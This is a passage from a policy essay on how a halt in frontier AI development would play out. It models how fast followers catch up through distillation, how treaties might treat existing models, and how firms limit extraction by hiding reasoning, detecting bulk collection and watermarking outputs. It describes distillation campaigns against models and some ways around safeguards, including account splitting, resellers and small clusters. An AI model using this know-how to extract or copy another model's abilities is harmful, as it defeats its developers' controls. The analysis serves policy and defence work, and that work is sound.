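| 6 | 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 3 | 1.5 | 11 months | 3 months | 5.5 months |
| 0 | 2 | Never quite | None | 4 months |

A follower that depends heavily on distillation closes the gap fastest when everyone halts and slowest when only the leader halts.

The column for the follower's lead after two years also shows how far the world frontier would rise above the level at which the leader stopped. For someone concerned with how soon dangerous AI appears anywhere, this matters more than who is ahead. A one-sided halt of two years would cut the rise from 24 months of progress to 18 if the follower were self-sufficient, and to 3 if its homegrown speed were only a quarter of the leader's.

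The first and last rows are both unlikely. Epoch AI doubts that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can innovate as fast as the leaders. Testing new algorithms takes a lot of compute, and the richest companies can outbid others for researchers. This makes h = 12 unlikely. An h of 0 is also unlikely, because the follower does its own large training runs and reinforcement learning, which distillation doesn't replace.

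How much the followers depend on the leader hardly matters in a very short halt. Every follower in the table initially improves at the leader's old speed, so the leader loses about one month of its lead in the first month. Abu Baker argues that the United States would keep its lead through a slowdown of about a month, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could begin one on their own. With a lead of several months, the first claim is right however dependent the followers are.

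The leader's lead after a restart depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from its own research and how much from distillation. Suppose the leader halts alone for six months and then resumes at full speed. In the illustration with h = 6 and k = 1, its lead falls to 1.3 months and recovers to 4.3 within a year, because its own research is still twice as fast as the follower's. Against a self-sufficient follower, the lead falls to zero and stays there, because both now improve at the same speed.

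### What the equation leaves out

The equation assumes that the follower can learn from the leader's best model. If the leader withholds a model that is two months ahead of anything on sale, a mutual halt would shrink the gap towards two months instead of zero.

A student that can't fully match its teacher has the same effect. If imitation stops one month short, the two margins add up to a lasting gap of three months. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher captured the same broad set of abilities. A single k is also too simple, because checkable skills might transfer in weeks, while scattered knowledge might take years or never transfer. The measured gap would then fall steeply at first and level off well before reaching zero.

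Copying algorithms adds a delay that the equation also leaves out. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, seven months after its release. Even a developer that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. During a one-sided halt, the leader doesn't use those months to improve as it would in a race, so the follower can work through a backlog of published ideas without falling further behind.

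AI-assisted research is the most serious omission, because it makes h and g depend on how good each side's models already are. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged its gains noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. By December 祁 thought that AI improving its own successors might matter more to the contest than compute or distillation. This favours the leader in a race, because the leader has the best models and the most chips to run them on, but in a one-sided halt only the follower is allowed to use it to build stronger models. Suppose the follower's homegrown speed rises from 6 to 12 as its models approach the leader's. The gap then closes at a steady 12 months a year, and the follower catches up in 6 months instead of 8.3.

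The mutual case also rests on an assumption, since setting g and h to zero means that both the compute cap and the research restrictions work. If small-scale research continued and the leader did it faster, say making 3 months of progress a year against the follower's 1.5, the gap would settle at 1.5 months instead of disappearing.

Policy can also change the parameters before a halt begins. 祁 sees the gap widening again in the second half of 2026 and attributes this partly to American companies limiting what others can learn from their models, though he says the timing of releases might explain it. In the illustration, halving k would eventually double the racing gap to 12 months. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the outcome, describes two scenarios for 2028 that differ in whether the United States stops distillation and tightens its chip export controls. Stopping distillation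 would lower k and tightening export controls would lower h, but only the tighter controls would still slow a follower that had already caught up.

### Six months or a year

Scher and colleagues expect a pause by the United States alone to provide six months of delay, a figure they take from the gap between American and Chinese models on Artificial Analysis's index. Their estimate treats that gap as the time the follower would need to close it. This corresponds to the row with h = 12 in the model, where the follower continues at full speed after the leader stops because none of its earlier progress depended on the leader's.

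In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from a similar gap, a "raw" American lead of four to eight months, and estimate a catch-up time of about a year. They argue that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and would stop if American progress did. Their post doesn't give the calculation. With a racing gap of six months, the model produces a catch-up time of one year when h is about 2.4, which means the follower's own research is a fifth as fast as the leader's. The required h is sensitive to the starting gap, ranging from below 1 for a four-month lead to about 5 for an eight-month lead.

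The two estimates differ mainly in the value they use for h. Six months is close to a minimum, because a follower should slow down once it has no stronger model to learn from. But six months could be too long if the follower's research sped up, either through better AI assistance or because the Chinese government pooled the country's chips in a single project. A year is more plausible than six months only if most of the follower's speed comes from the leader, which nobody has established.

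Neither figure estimates the time until something catastrophic exists. Scher and colleagues note that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues also don't treat the lead as permanently lost after a year, because they write that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. They think a year used well would reduce the risk substantially, but that domestic action can provide little more time than that, while an international agreement could provide years or decades.

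### Could one country slow everyone?

The newsletter essay *America First* takes the dependence argument further. It points out that people often hold two conflicting beliefs: that the United States can't slow down without China, because China would overtake it, and that Chinese models advance by borrowing from American ones. If the second belief is true, slowing American models would also slow Chinese ones, and a treaty might be unnecessary. Unilateral action might then be nearly as effective as global action and much faster to arrange.

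The argument depends on h, the follower's homegrown speed, being small. A large k isn't enough, since a follower can distil very efficiently and still have strong research of its own. But the argument works reasonably well even if h isn't zero. At a homegrown speed of one month a year, the follower in the illustration would take 16 months to catch up with a halted leader and would then move ahead by one month a year. At six months a year, the argument fails within the first year.

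The essay calls the idea speculation and says the evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets", including one researcher's rough breakdown of where Kimi K3's abilities came from. It also acknowledges that Chinese teams invented several techniques that American developers now use, which is evidence against a very small h. The essay asks for a measurement of how much of each foreign release derives from the public abilities of American models. That would help, but it isn't quite the same as measuring how fast a follower could improve without those models. A follower might owe half its present skill to American models and still advance quickly without them, if it had borrowed because borrowing was cheaper.

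The essay adds that American companies could keep their lead by slowing the release of new abilities more than their internal work. That would hold followers back, but it would do little to address fears about what the leader's own unreleased models might do, which are the main reason for wanting a halt.

Lifland and colleagues make a more cautious version of the argument. They think slower American progress would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. They claim only that this gives the United States breathing room. They also hope that China might slow down too because it wants AI development to be safe, but their argument for domestic pacing doesn't depend on China doing so.

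### Chips as the lasting lead

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, thinks the easily stolen lead in models is the wrong thing to protect. The lead in computing power is about 9 to 1, or roughly 7 to 1 according to Wang in Freedom Frequency, and would take years to erase. A halt on training would leave this lead intact, since the same data centres could run existing models.

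Parrack estimates research speed by comparing the compute of individual companies. The American total is spread over several companies, so a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research roughly 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally capable models. More chips allow more experiments at once and more AI researchers working in parallel, but many experiments can't begin until earlier ones have finished, and parallel teams duplicate some of each other's work.

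That figure fits a simple rule:

research speed ratio = (compute ratio)^a

With a = 0.5, speed grows as the square root of compute, so 3.5 times the compute gives 1.87 times the speed, and doubling the speed takes four times the compute. With a = 0.4, 3.5 times the compute would give only 1.65 times the speed, and with a = 0.8 it would give about 2.7 times. A higher exponent would be reasonable if AI did most of the research, because chips would then run the AI researchers as well as the experiments.

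Parrack's ratio of 1.87 is close to the ratio of 2 between g and h in the illustration. If compute alone explained the difference in homegrown speed, h would be 6.4 and, for a six-month racing gap, k would be 0.93. A follower would then catch a halted leader in about eight months, which is between the two estimates above.

Parrack is mainly interested in pacing. At equal capability, an American company could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with 29% (1/3.5) of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Or it could use 57% of its compute for research, twice as much as its rival, and "grow its lead". He also suspects that a steadier pace would slow research less than it seems to, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

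The claim that the lead would grow depends on the exponent relating research speed to compute, and it holds only if little leaks to the follower. Under the square-root rule, doubling research compute makes research 1.4 times as fast. In the illustration, that gives the leader a speed of g = 8.5 against the follower's h = 6. With a leakage rate of k = 1, the lead would shrink from 6 months to about 2.5, and the leader would have to cut k by nearly 60% to hold it at 6. Parrack partly anticipates this, since he wants companies to use the time gained by pacing to secure their models against theft. Lifland and colleagues agree that pacing while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when AI becomes superhuman than racing with poor security, because a single theft can eliminate the whole lead.

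The gap also depends on how many advanced chips reach China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for the computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If the American government allowed sales of advanced chips to China, the advantage would drop to about 2 times. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, a tenfold advantage would make American research 3.2 times as fast as China's, and a twofold advantage would make it 1.4 times as fast.

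Astral Codex Ten also estimates that a tenfold compute advantage corresponds to a lead of one to two years. The measured gap between models is shorter, which makes sense if followers borrow from the leader. Epoch AI likewise guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it.

Parrack also argues that compute would be worth having even if the research advantage produced no lead. With models at parity, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, in the economy or in defence. If China put half its compute into research and America matched that amount once, America would have 17 times as much left for deployment (8.5 units to 0.5, where China's total is one unit). If three American companies each matched it separately, the ratio would be 15. However, Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of accepting somewhat weaker models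 and deploying them faster in factories, robots and weapons, which could let a country with fewer AI workers get more out of them.

The chip lead is the slowest of these advantages to disappear, but it isn't permanent. According to Astral Codex Ten, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. If the US alone halted for a year or two, it would keep most of its compute advantage, and the option of restarting would still be valuable. But the halt that Scher and colleagues have in mind might last for decades.

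## Whether existing models stay usable under a halt

All these estimates assume that existing models keep running throughout a halt, so that followers can keep learning from them. But negotiators could grandfather those models (exempt them because they existed before the rules took effect) completely, partly or hardly at all.

### Four rules for old models

| Rule | Teachers left to followers | Benefit kept | What inspectors must establish |
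|---|---|---|---|
| Full use, including further training | All | All, including improved versions | Nobody is pre-training a large new model |
| Use without further large training | All, but with limits on training students | Nearly all | Chips that run old models are not also training |
| Use only in supervised facilities | Open-weight models, plus whatever supervisors allow | Most commercial use, little private use | No weights have left, and no outside cluster can run them |
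| Withdrawal of the strongest | The next best models | Whatever weaker models can do | Every copy is gone or idle |

The most permissive rule would ban only large new pre-training runs. Inspectors would just need to look for thousands of chips working together for months. But developers could still put unlimited compute into post-training their existing models. Post-training has produced much of the recent progress, so the leader could keep advancing during the halt.

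The AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is stricter. Semafor reports that it has the United States and China cooperate on a temporary pause of frontier research. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says the whole world would stop all new training runs, probably with "inference-only verification", meaning checks that chips only run finished models. Every existing model could still be used as a teacher, but followers could not train students on any chips the inspectors knew about. They could still have an old model write millions of worked solutions during the pause and save the text to train on afterward. A few billion tokens fit on a memory stick, so the rule would delay some of the catching up but not prevent it.

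The tools for such checks are only partly ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes from deliberately pessimistic assumptions that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. But Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, list kits for converting data centres to inference among the things engineers still have to build. Scher and colleagues suggest using slow cables between chips, because training needs much faster connections than inference. That would stop a frontier training run but not necessarily a distillation run. Training a 30-billion-parameter student takes about 480 gigabytes of memory, and a single server with eight H100s has 640, so the student can be trained on one server without using the cables.

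Under the third rule, owners would keep their models but run them only in monitored data centres, where supervisors could look for anyone collecting answers in bulk. MIRI's draft partly does this by requiring monitoring of clusters of more than 16 H100s, but its inspectors check whether the chips are being used for training and don't examine the models' outputs.

Smaller clusters are the weak point of a halt because even 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the top open-weight models at about one terabyte each. If such a model used 100 billion parameters per token, the cluster could generate a dataset the size of DeepSeek's in little more than a day at full efficiency, or in under two weeks at 10% efficiency. Kimi K3 would not quite fit, since its 2.8 trillion parameters need 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, but the cluster's owner could compress it further or keep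 part of it in slower memory.

The benefits of old models are a strong reason not to restrict them more than necessary. The Institute for Progress (IFP) sees "huge value in more broadly diffusing existing AI capabilities", and a halt would free chips for that purpose. Barnett adds that continued use makes a halt politically easier. Switching the chips off would be the easiest option to verify, but it would sacrifice those benefits.

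### What MIRI's draft allows

MIRI's draft combines the second rule with some of the third. Owners may run old models, though large clusters must be in monitored facilities. They may also continue training those models, up to the post-training limit.

Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement partly because developers had already published the weights of many of the 50 to 100 models above the draft's main limit. They argue that governments could not stop people from using those models but could stop anyone from making large modifications. Without the post-training limit, a developer could put nearly as much compute again into a model that was already over the main limit.

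The exemption for existing models is also meant as an incentive to join, since a country that accepts supervision can keep its AI services. But if inspectors can't confirm what a cluster is doing, its owner must power it off. A country that leaves the agreement must give up its large clusters and show that it cannot deploy "systems above the Agreement thresholds". Read literally, that phrase covers most of the models the agreement had let it keep.

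Limiting changes to an old model does not stop developers from using it to train a new one. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* observes that developers can already reproduce most or all of a model's performance cheaply through distillation.

No article of the draft deals directly with distillation. Most distillation runs stay within the limits on training, and running the teacher model looks like permitted inference. The article on research restricts research into new methods that would make training much cheaper, but a developer following a published distillation recipe isn't doing research.

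The draft also contains a general promise not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Copying existing abilities would hardly count. In their notes on chip production, Scher and colleagues mention a possible further restriction, barring countries outside the agreement from using models through APIs, but they do not connect it with distillation.

The omission is reasonable because MIRI's draft is meant to prevent superintelligence, and a student model that stays near its teacher's level doesn't bring superintelligence closer. The omission matters more to a government that cares who holds the lead or fears what a rival could do after leaving the agreement. It would also matter to MIRI if the teacher were dangerous.

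An exempt model can also become more capable without further training, and a model that gives better answers is usually a more useful teacher. PauseAI, a campaign group, warns that some runtime innovations "could drastically change what can be done with existing models". Scher and colleagues want their technical body to watch for prompting methods that make an old AI perform much better. However, their article on testing covers models that developers train within the new limits, so an old model that nobody has trained further seems to fall outside it.

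### Open-weight models as permanent teachers

Open-weight models can be used as teachers indefinitely under any of the four rules, at least by people with enough unmonitored chips to run them. A company can close its API, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Open-weight models also provide the token probabilities that a closed provider can withhold, and nobody can log the requests or cut off a suspicious customer.

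Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the best of these teachers, is three to six months behind the best closed models, depending on the measure. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo, another open-weight model, 177 days behind. If a halt began now and governments withdrew every closed model, followers would lose access to at most those last few months of progress.

Models that stay available during a halt help some followers much more than others. Moonshot has little to learn from K3.1 Pro, its own model. The models it could still learn from are mostly closed American ones, which a halt could in principle put out of its reach. A developer two years behind could learn a great deal from K3.1 Pro, whether or not Claude and GPT stayed available. Permanently available models therefore do more to help the rest of the world catch up with Moonshot than to help Moonshot catch up with Anthropic. This makes them most relevant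 to countries outside a deal between the United States and China.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

Withdrawing the strongest models would deprive followers of teachers to distill from, but one state could not confirm that another had deleted its models. Barnett argues that even tamper-proof logs of the whole training run would not be enough to confirm deletion, because an attacker can sometimes recover weights from physical traces such as a chip's power consumption. The developer could do this more easily than any spy because it controls the hardware, so even a government that had deleted everything could not prove it.

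Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe or substantially help to build another model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. Once such a model exists, other countries have to assume that a copy survives, and a limit on training no longer protects them. At a minimum, they would have to monitor what its developer runs and watch for weights leaving the premises, but somebody might have taken a copy before the monitoring began.

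If the weights had leaked, the controls would have to cover every cluster that could run the model. A few chips are enough for that, so inspectors would have to check far more places than under a limit on training. They could look for forbidden work, such as weapons design or AI research, or confirm that chips ran only approved models. Barnett thinks it would be much easier never to train the model.

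Withdrawing a leader's best model could at least slow followers, even if nobody could verify that it had been deleted. A leader that secretly kept the model couldn't openly sell access to it and would have no reason to let rivals query it, so followers would lose their teacher whether or not a copy survived. But they wouldn't know whether the leader was still using the model, perhaps to train students of its own, so they might refuse to give up their own models.

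### Models that are safe to copy

The case for letting existing models run depends on a judgement about how capable they are, and that judgement goes out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence substantially closer just by being used. Barnett's 2026 paper also assumes that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous. But in September 2026 Amodei argued for slowing down partly because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. If he is right, the strongest current models may already count as dangerous under Barnett's definition, which includes models that substantially help to build dangerous ones.

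A company can filter its model's answers and suspend customers who misuse it, but those controls don't carry over to a downloaded copy or to a student model trained on the answers. A model is therefore fit for a general exemption only if the world could tolerate many people having something close to it, without the safeguards and with the freedom to modify it.

The date of the halt therefore determines how capable the exempted models are. A halt in mid-2025 would have left models around R1's level as the permanent teachers. One that began today would leave K3.1 Pro and closed models several months ahead of it. Scher and colleagues say a halt must come before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would need controls on inference as well as training. Neither they nor Barnett can say when someone will train such a system. Developers can't reliably predict what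 a model will be able to do before they train it, and Barnett warns that governments may recognise the threshold for a dangerous system only after developers have crossed it.

Under a late halt, negotiators could let weaker existing models run freely and confine the strongest closed ones to supervised facilities, provided their weights had not already leaked. This would preserve most everyday uses and reduce the number of sites to watch. It wouldn't restrict a dangerous open-weight model, so the decision to publish weights matters more as models become more capable.

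### The rush to finish before the cutoff

A grandfather clause rewards anyone who finishes a model just before it takes effect. Under MIRI's draft, a very large model finished the day before the agreement takes effect could run for decades, but finishing it a day later would be illegal. Barnett expects that governments anticipating a ban might stockpile chips, and developers would have a similar reason to hurry their largest training runs. They might also cut back on testing, in which case the last models finished before the halt, which everybody would learn from for years, would be the ones their makers had examined least.

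Developers would probably have time for such a rush, since pre-training takes weeks or months and a treaty could easily take longer to negotiate. At the leader's usual pace, each month between the announcement and the cutoff would raise the capped frontier by a month of progress, and a rush would raise it further. MIRI sketches a slow path by which an agreement might come about, in which governments first share information, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The notifications would at least let governments see a rush.

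Under the draft, the owner of a hidden site could also train a new model after the cutoff and present it as an old one. Countries have 120 days from the draft's entry into force to find and register their large clusters. In that time, a site with 1,000 H100s could perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit for new models. Scher and colleagues think it is unclear whether governments could find a site of that size.

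The draft requires a register of chips but not of models. Negotiators could close this gap by having owners file a cryptographic fingerprint of each exempt model on the day of the cutoff. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model file and doesn't reveal the weights. Any later model would produce a different code.

### Ships, warheads and weights

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. The treaty capped the displacement of warships and named the ships to be scrapped, and the United States and the other naval powers had to destroy dozens. The limits in the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to each phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads.

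These treaties show that great powers sometimes give up weapons they have already paid for. They are poor precedents for withdrawing AI models, because a model, unlike a battleship, can be copied onto a portable drive before it is withdrawn. Like the naval treaty, MIRI's draft sets its limit below the largest existing models, but it lets those models keep running. The comparison fits chips better. Under the draft, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

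The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a closer parallel to MIRI's reasoning about released weights. It left underground nuclear tests legal because other countries had difficulty detecting them.

The nearest precedent for the treatment of existing models is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognised the arsenals of states that already had nuclear weapons and barred its other members from acquiring them. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher describes access to nuclear power as compensation for the countries that agreed not to acquire the weapons. Continued use of old models could similarly compensate countries for accepting a halt.

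The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty prevented a rush to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state by counting only countries that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature. A halt could likewise exempt only models completed before some past date. That date could be harder to verify, because other countries can usually detect a nuclear explosion, while a model's completion date may appear only in its developer's records. Governments would also have to withdraw newer models, and could not prove that every copy had been deleted. Selling those models would still be illegal, which would remove much of the commercial reward for rushing to finish them before a halt.

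Critics have long complained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the countries that armed first, and an exemption for existing models invites the same objection. Under MIRI's limits, a country without a model like R1 could not lawfully train one from scratch the way R1 was trained, while countries with stronger models could keep using them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as "technologically enforced containment". Plan A tries to avoid this by giving China access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Friedman thinks those concessions could make the plan unacceptable in Washington.

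The complaint is weaker for AI models than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass on their weapons, but anyone can download K3.1 Pro, and followers can distil closed models as long as they have access to them. This leakage worries the leader, but it makes the exemption for existing models easier for everyone else to accept. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the costs of their agreement.

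Distillation doesn't give followers more chips. Parrack describes a ninefold American lead in compute, and much of that extra compute would go unused if a halt shut down existing models. Exempting those models would therefore still favour the United States after followers had caught up with them.

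## Limiting access to frontier models

A company can keep a model in use and still make it harder to distill by choosing its customers, limiting how much they use the model, and hiding part of its output. The leading American companies already do most of this, so there is some evidence on how well each control works.

| Control | Distillation it obstructs | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the model unreleased | Every method | Nobody outside the company or its partners benefits |
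| Vetting customers | Every method, if followers can't pass as someone else | Delay, paperwork and less privacy, worst for individuals and small firms |
| Regional bans | Every method, for followers in the region | Ordinary users there lose the service |
| Usage limits | Methods that need answers in bulk | Heavy users run out |
| Hiding or summarising reasoning | Training on worked solutions and agent records | Users can't check how the model reached its answer |
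| Withholding token probabilities | Matching the full distribution, standard on-policy distillation | Developers can't see how sure the model was of each word |
| Detecting suspicious use | Bulk collection by any method | Some innocent requests fail, and the company watches more closely |
| Marking outputs | None directly, but it can expose the student later | Slightly constrained wording, and a risk of false accusations |

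### Unreleased models and selected customers

Keeping a model unreleased is the most effective control, because a follower can't distil a model it can't query. It also denies the model's benefits to everyone without access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China published that May, the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to the model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a leader trains its public models on an unreleased model's outputs, followers can still gain some of the unreleased model's ability by distilling the public ones.

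Regional bans and customer vetting have a poor record. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but Chinese developers collected millions of its answers. CNAS found one reseller of Claude access with more than 50,000 transactions. Many of the resellers' customers only want help with programming, translation or drafting. The ban deprives these people of a legitimate service, and their ordinary traffic makes bulk collection harder to spot.

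Developers often can't vet the people who use their models, because cloud companies also sell access. Amazon promises its cloud customers that it will not share their prompts or the model's answers with the developer. CNAS points out that cloud companies also have less reason to worry about distillation, since they profit from offering many models, including those of the Chinese developers accused of it.

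Usage limits depend on vetting, because someone can spread requests across many accounts. With a limit of 1,000 answers a day, one account would need 800 days to collect a dataset the size of DeepSeek's, but a hundred accounts would need only eight. A limit strict enough to stop a hundred accounts working together would also cut off many honest software companies.

### Hidden reasoning and missing probabilities

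Anthropic thinks distillers most want the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that the company trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The student trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Summarising is therefore a worthwhile obstacle to distillation, but far from a complete one. The two scores don't show how much the student learned from the summaries, because that depends on what it could do before training.

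Since then Anthropic has further restricted access to the reasoning. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the record of a conversation with its newest models, and older models can't read the newer ones' reasoning. On its support pages, Anthropic warns that some honest customers will have to change their software, including programs that shorten a long conversation or switch tools partway through.

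Anthropic said that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). If so, they must have been extracting a good deal of reasoning earlier. That supports Lambert, who thought they were getting it, over Sokhansanj, who had seen no evidence that they obtained it in full.

Companies have withheld token probabilities for years, with little harm except to researchers and to developers who use them to flag doubtful answers. Experiments by Yang and colleagues showed that a student model learns less from text alone, but the followers behind the 2026 campaigns evidently thought the text was worth collecting.

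### Detecting collection in progress

A company can look for signs of bulk collection in the prompts, the customer's identity, the origin of the traffic and the pattern of use over time, but none of these is conclusive. In *Issue Brief: Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, lists the usual ways of extracting a model's abilities and acknowledges that each has innocent uses. For example, teachers ask for step-by-step solutions, and researchers ask one model to grade another.

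Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) contains the best figures on detection so far. The company estimates that its new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. It also says that it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt, and that its classifier flags fewer than 0.1% of innocent requests.

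That error rate is low, but most requests don't come from distillers. Suppose 1,000 out of every million do. A classifier that caught all of those and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other 999,000 would block 999 legitimate requests along with the 1,000 from distillers. Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, so some legitimate customers pay for requests that were wrongly blocked.

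Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million. Trillions of tokens is far more than the 150 to 400 billion that Lambert estimated for the campaigns disclosed in February. Collection had probably grown, although the new total may include prompts and failed attempts.

Anthropic calls its evidence early, and the company can count only the data collection it detects. If some distillers learned to pass for ordinary customers, the company would not count their traffic, and its defences would look more effective than they were. The safeguards had also been in place for only weeks or months when Anthropic reported on them.

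An earlier attempt to restrict a model in secret drew complaints. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from the documentation for Claude Fable 5 about limiting the model's help with building frontier models. Goargula AI News (2026) reports that Anthropic had also been silently degrading Fable's answers when it suspected distillation, and that it apologised after researchers objected that this could corrupt their evaluations. Anthropic now sends suspicious requests to a weaker model and shows users that it has done so, which also alerts distillers. These complaints date from 10 and 11 June 2026, so Fable was already in use about three weeks before the release date that Moonshot's employee gave in the dispute over Kimi K3.

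### Marking the outputs

Watermarking is meant to make it possible to prove that someone collected a model's outputs, though it doesn't stop them from doing so. In one common design, a secret rule divides the vocabulary in half at each position, and the model slightly favours tokens from one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone who knows the rule can count the tokens from the favoured half. In 10,000 tokens of unmarked text, about 5,000 should come from that half, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,200 is four standard deviations above the expected number, and a count at least that high would occur by chance in about one in 30,000 unmarked texts.

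A student model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the watermark's bias in word choice. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a tester with access to the student's weights could detect this with high confidence even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked. But watermarked text spreads across the web, so a developer that never queried the teacher might train on some of it by accident. A positive test is therefore evidence that the student was trained on watermarked text, but other records are needed to show whether the developer collected the teacher's answers deliberately.

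Officials have begun to cite such marks. In July the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and said the government was finding "watermarks of our U.S. large language models" in Chinese ones, according to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk 2026). He may have meant statistical marks of this kind, in which case publishing the tests would strengthen the accusation considerably, or he may have meant that the models write like Claude or call themselves Claude, which is much weaker evidence.

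### What Washington has done

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios signed a White House memorandum on "adversarial distillation" that accused foreign entities, based mainly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) calls it the first major American response to AI companies' complaints. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the memorandum commits the administration to tell companies about distillation attempts and who is behind them, help companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. It imposes no penalties. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios also wrote that the copies do not reproduce the full abilities of the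 American originals.

A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify who had extracted abilities from American models, require a public list of those responsible, and allow the president to freeze their assets. Just Security considers the president's discretion over freezing assets a strength because the threat can be used in negotiations. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass the bill.

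In its May paper, Anthropic went further than the memorandum, asking Congress to state in law that distillation attacks are illegal and the government to make it easier for companies to share intelligence about them. Anthropic thinks that stopping distillation and closing gaps in the chip export controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It gives no separate estimate for distillation, so the forecast is little help in judging what access controls could achieve alone.

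Other proposals would restrict what followers can buy or sell. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. CNAS says the department does not currently treat answering API requests as supplying such goods, so listing a developer might not stop American companies from selling it access to a model. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would close that gap. Zhipu's case suggests that the gap matters. The department listed Zhipu, another Chinese developer, in January 2025, according to Just Security, and Anthropic says the company has distilled the cyber skills of leading American models, probably after the listing.

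Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation. Congress was instead considering bans on government purchases. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by Moonshot, Alibaba and others, along with any model substantially derived from them by distillation. This would reduce the market for a student model without making it harder to train. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that two members of the House introduced a bill later that month. It would require a federal standards agency to define distillation attacks and then write voluntary guidance on preventing them.

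The strongest sanctions could hurt the country that imposed them. Just Security's earlier article proposes adding the developers to the Entity List first and freezing their assets only if they continue, partly because China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. Sanctions would also cause problems for American firms that have built products on Chinese open models.

### Sharing information among companies

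One company's defences against distillation do little if its rivals sell access to equally good models. Suppose three companies offer equivalent models and one of them blocks 90% of attempts to collect training data from its model. A follower that splits its attempts evenly among the three still collects 70% as much data as before, and a follower that switches to the other two may lose nothing. Anthropic has urged its competitors to adopt similar defences for this reason.

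Companies could also detect more by comparing records, since each sees only the part of a campaign that reaches its own systems. Several share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, but their lawyers worry that cooperation between competitors might break antitrust law. In 2014 the American antitrust agencies settled a similar doubt about sharing cybersecurity information by stating that it was lawful if properly designed. Both CNAS and Just Security want the same assurance for distillation. CNAS suggests that companies exchange coded fingerprints of suspicious activity, as social media companies do with terrorist content, to find matches without reading each other's customers' prompts. It also notes that xAI was not a member of the forum in June.

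Governments can help by identifying the people behind anonymous accounts. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, requires defence and intelligence agencies to set up partnerships with willing companies within 120 days. The partnerships may cover threat intelligence, security testing and staff vetting.

### The case for narrower rules

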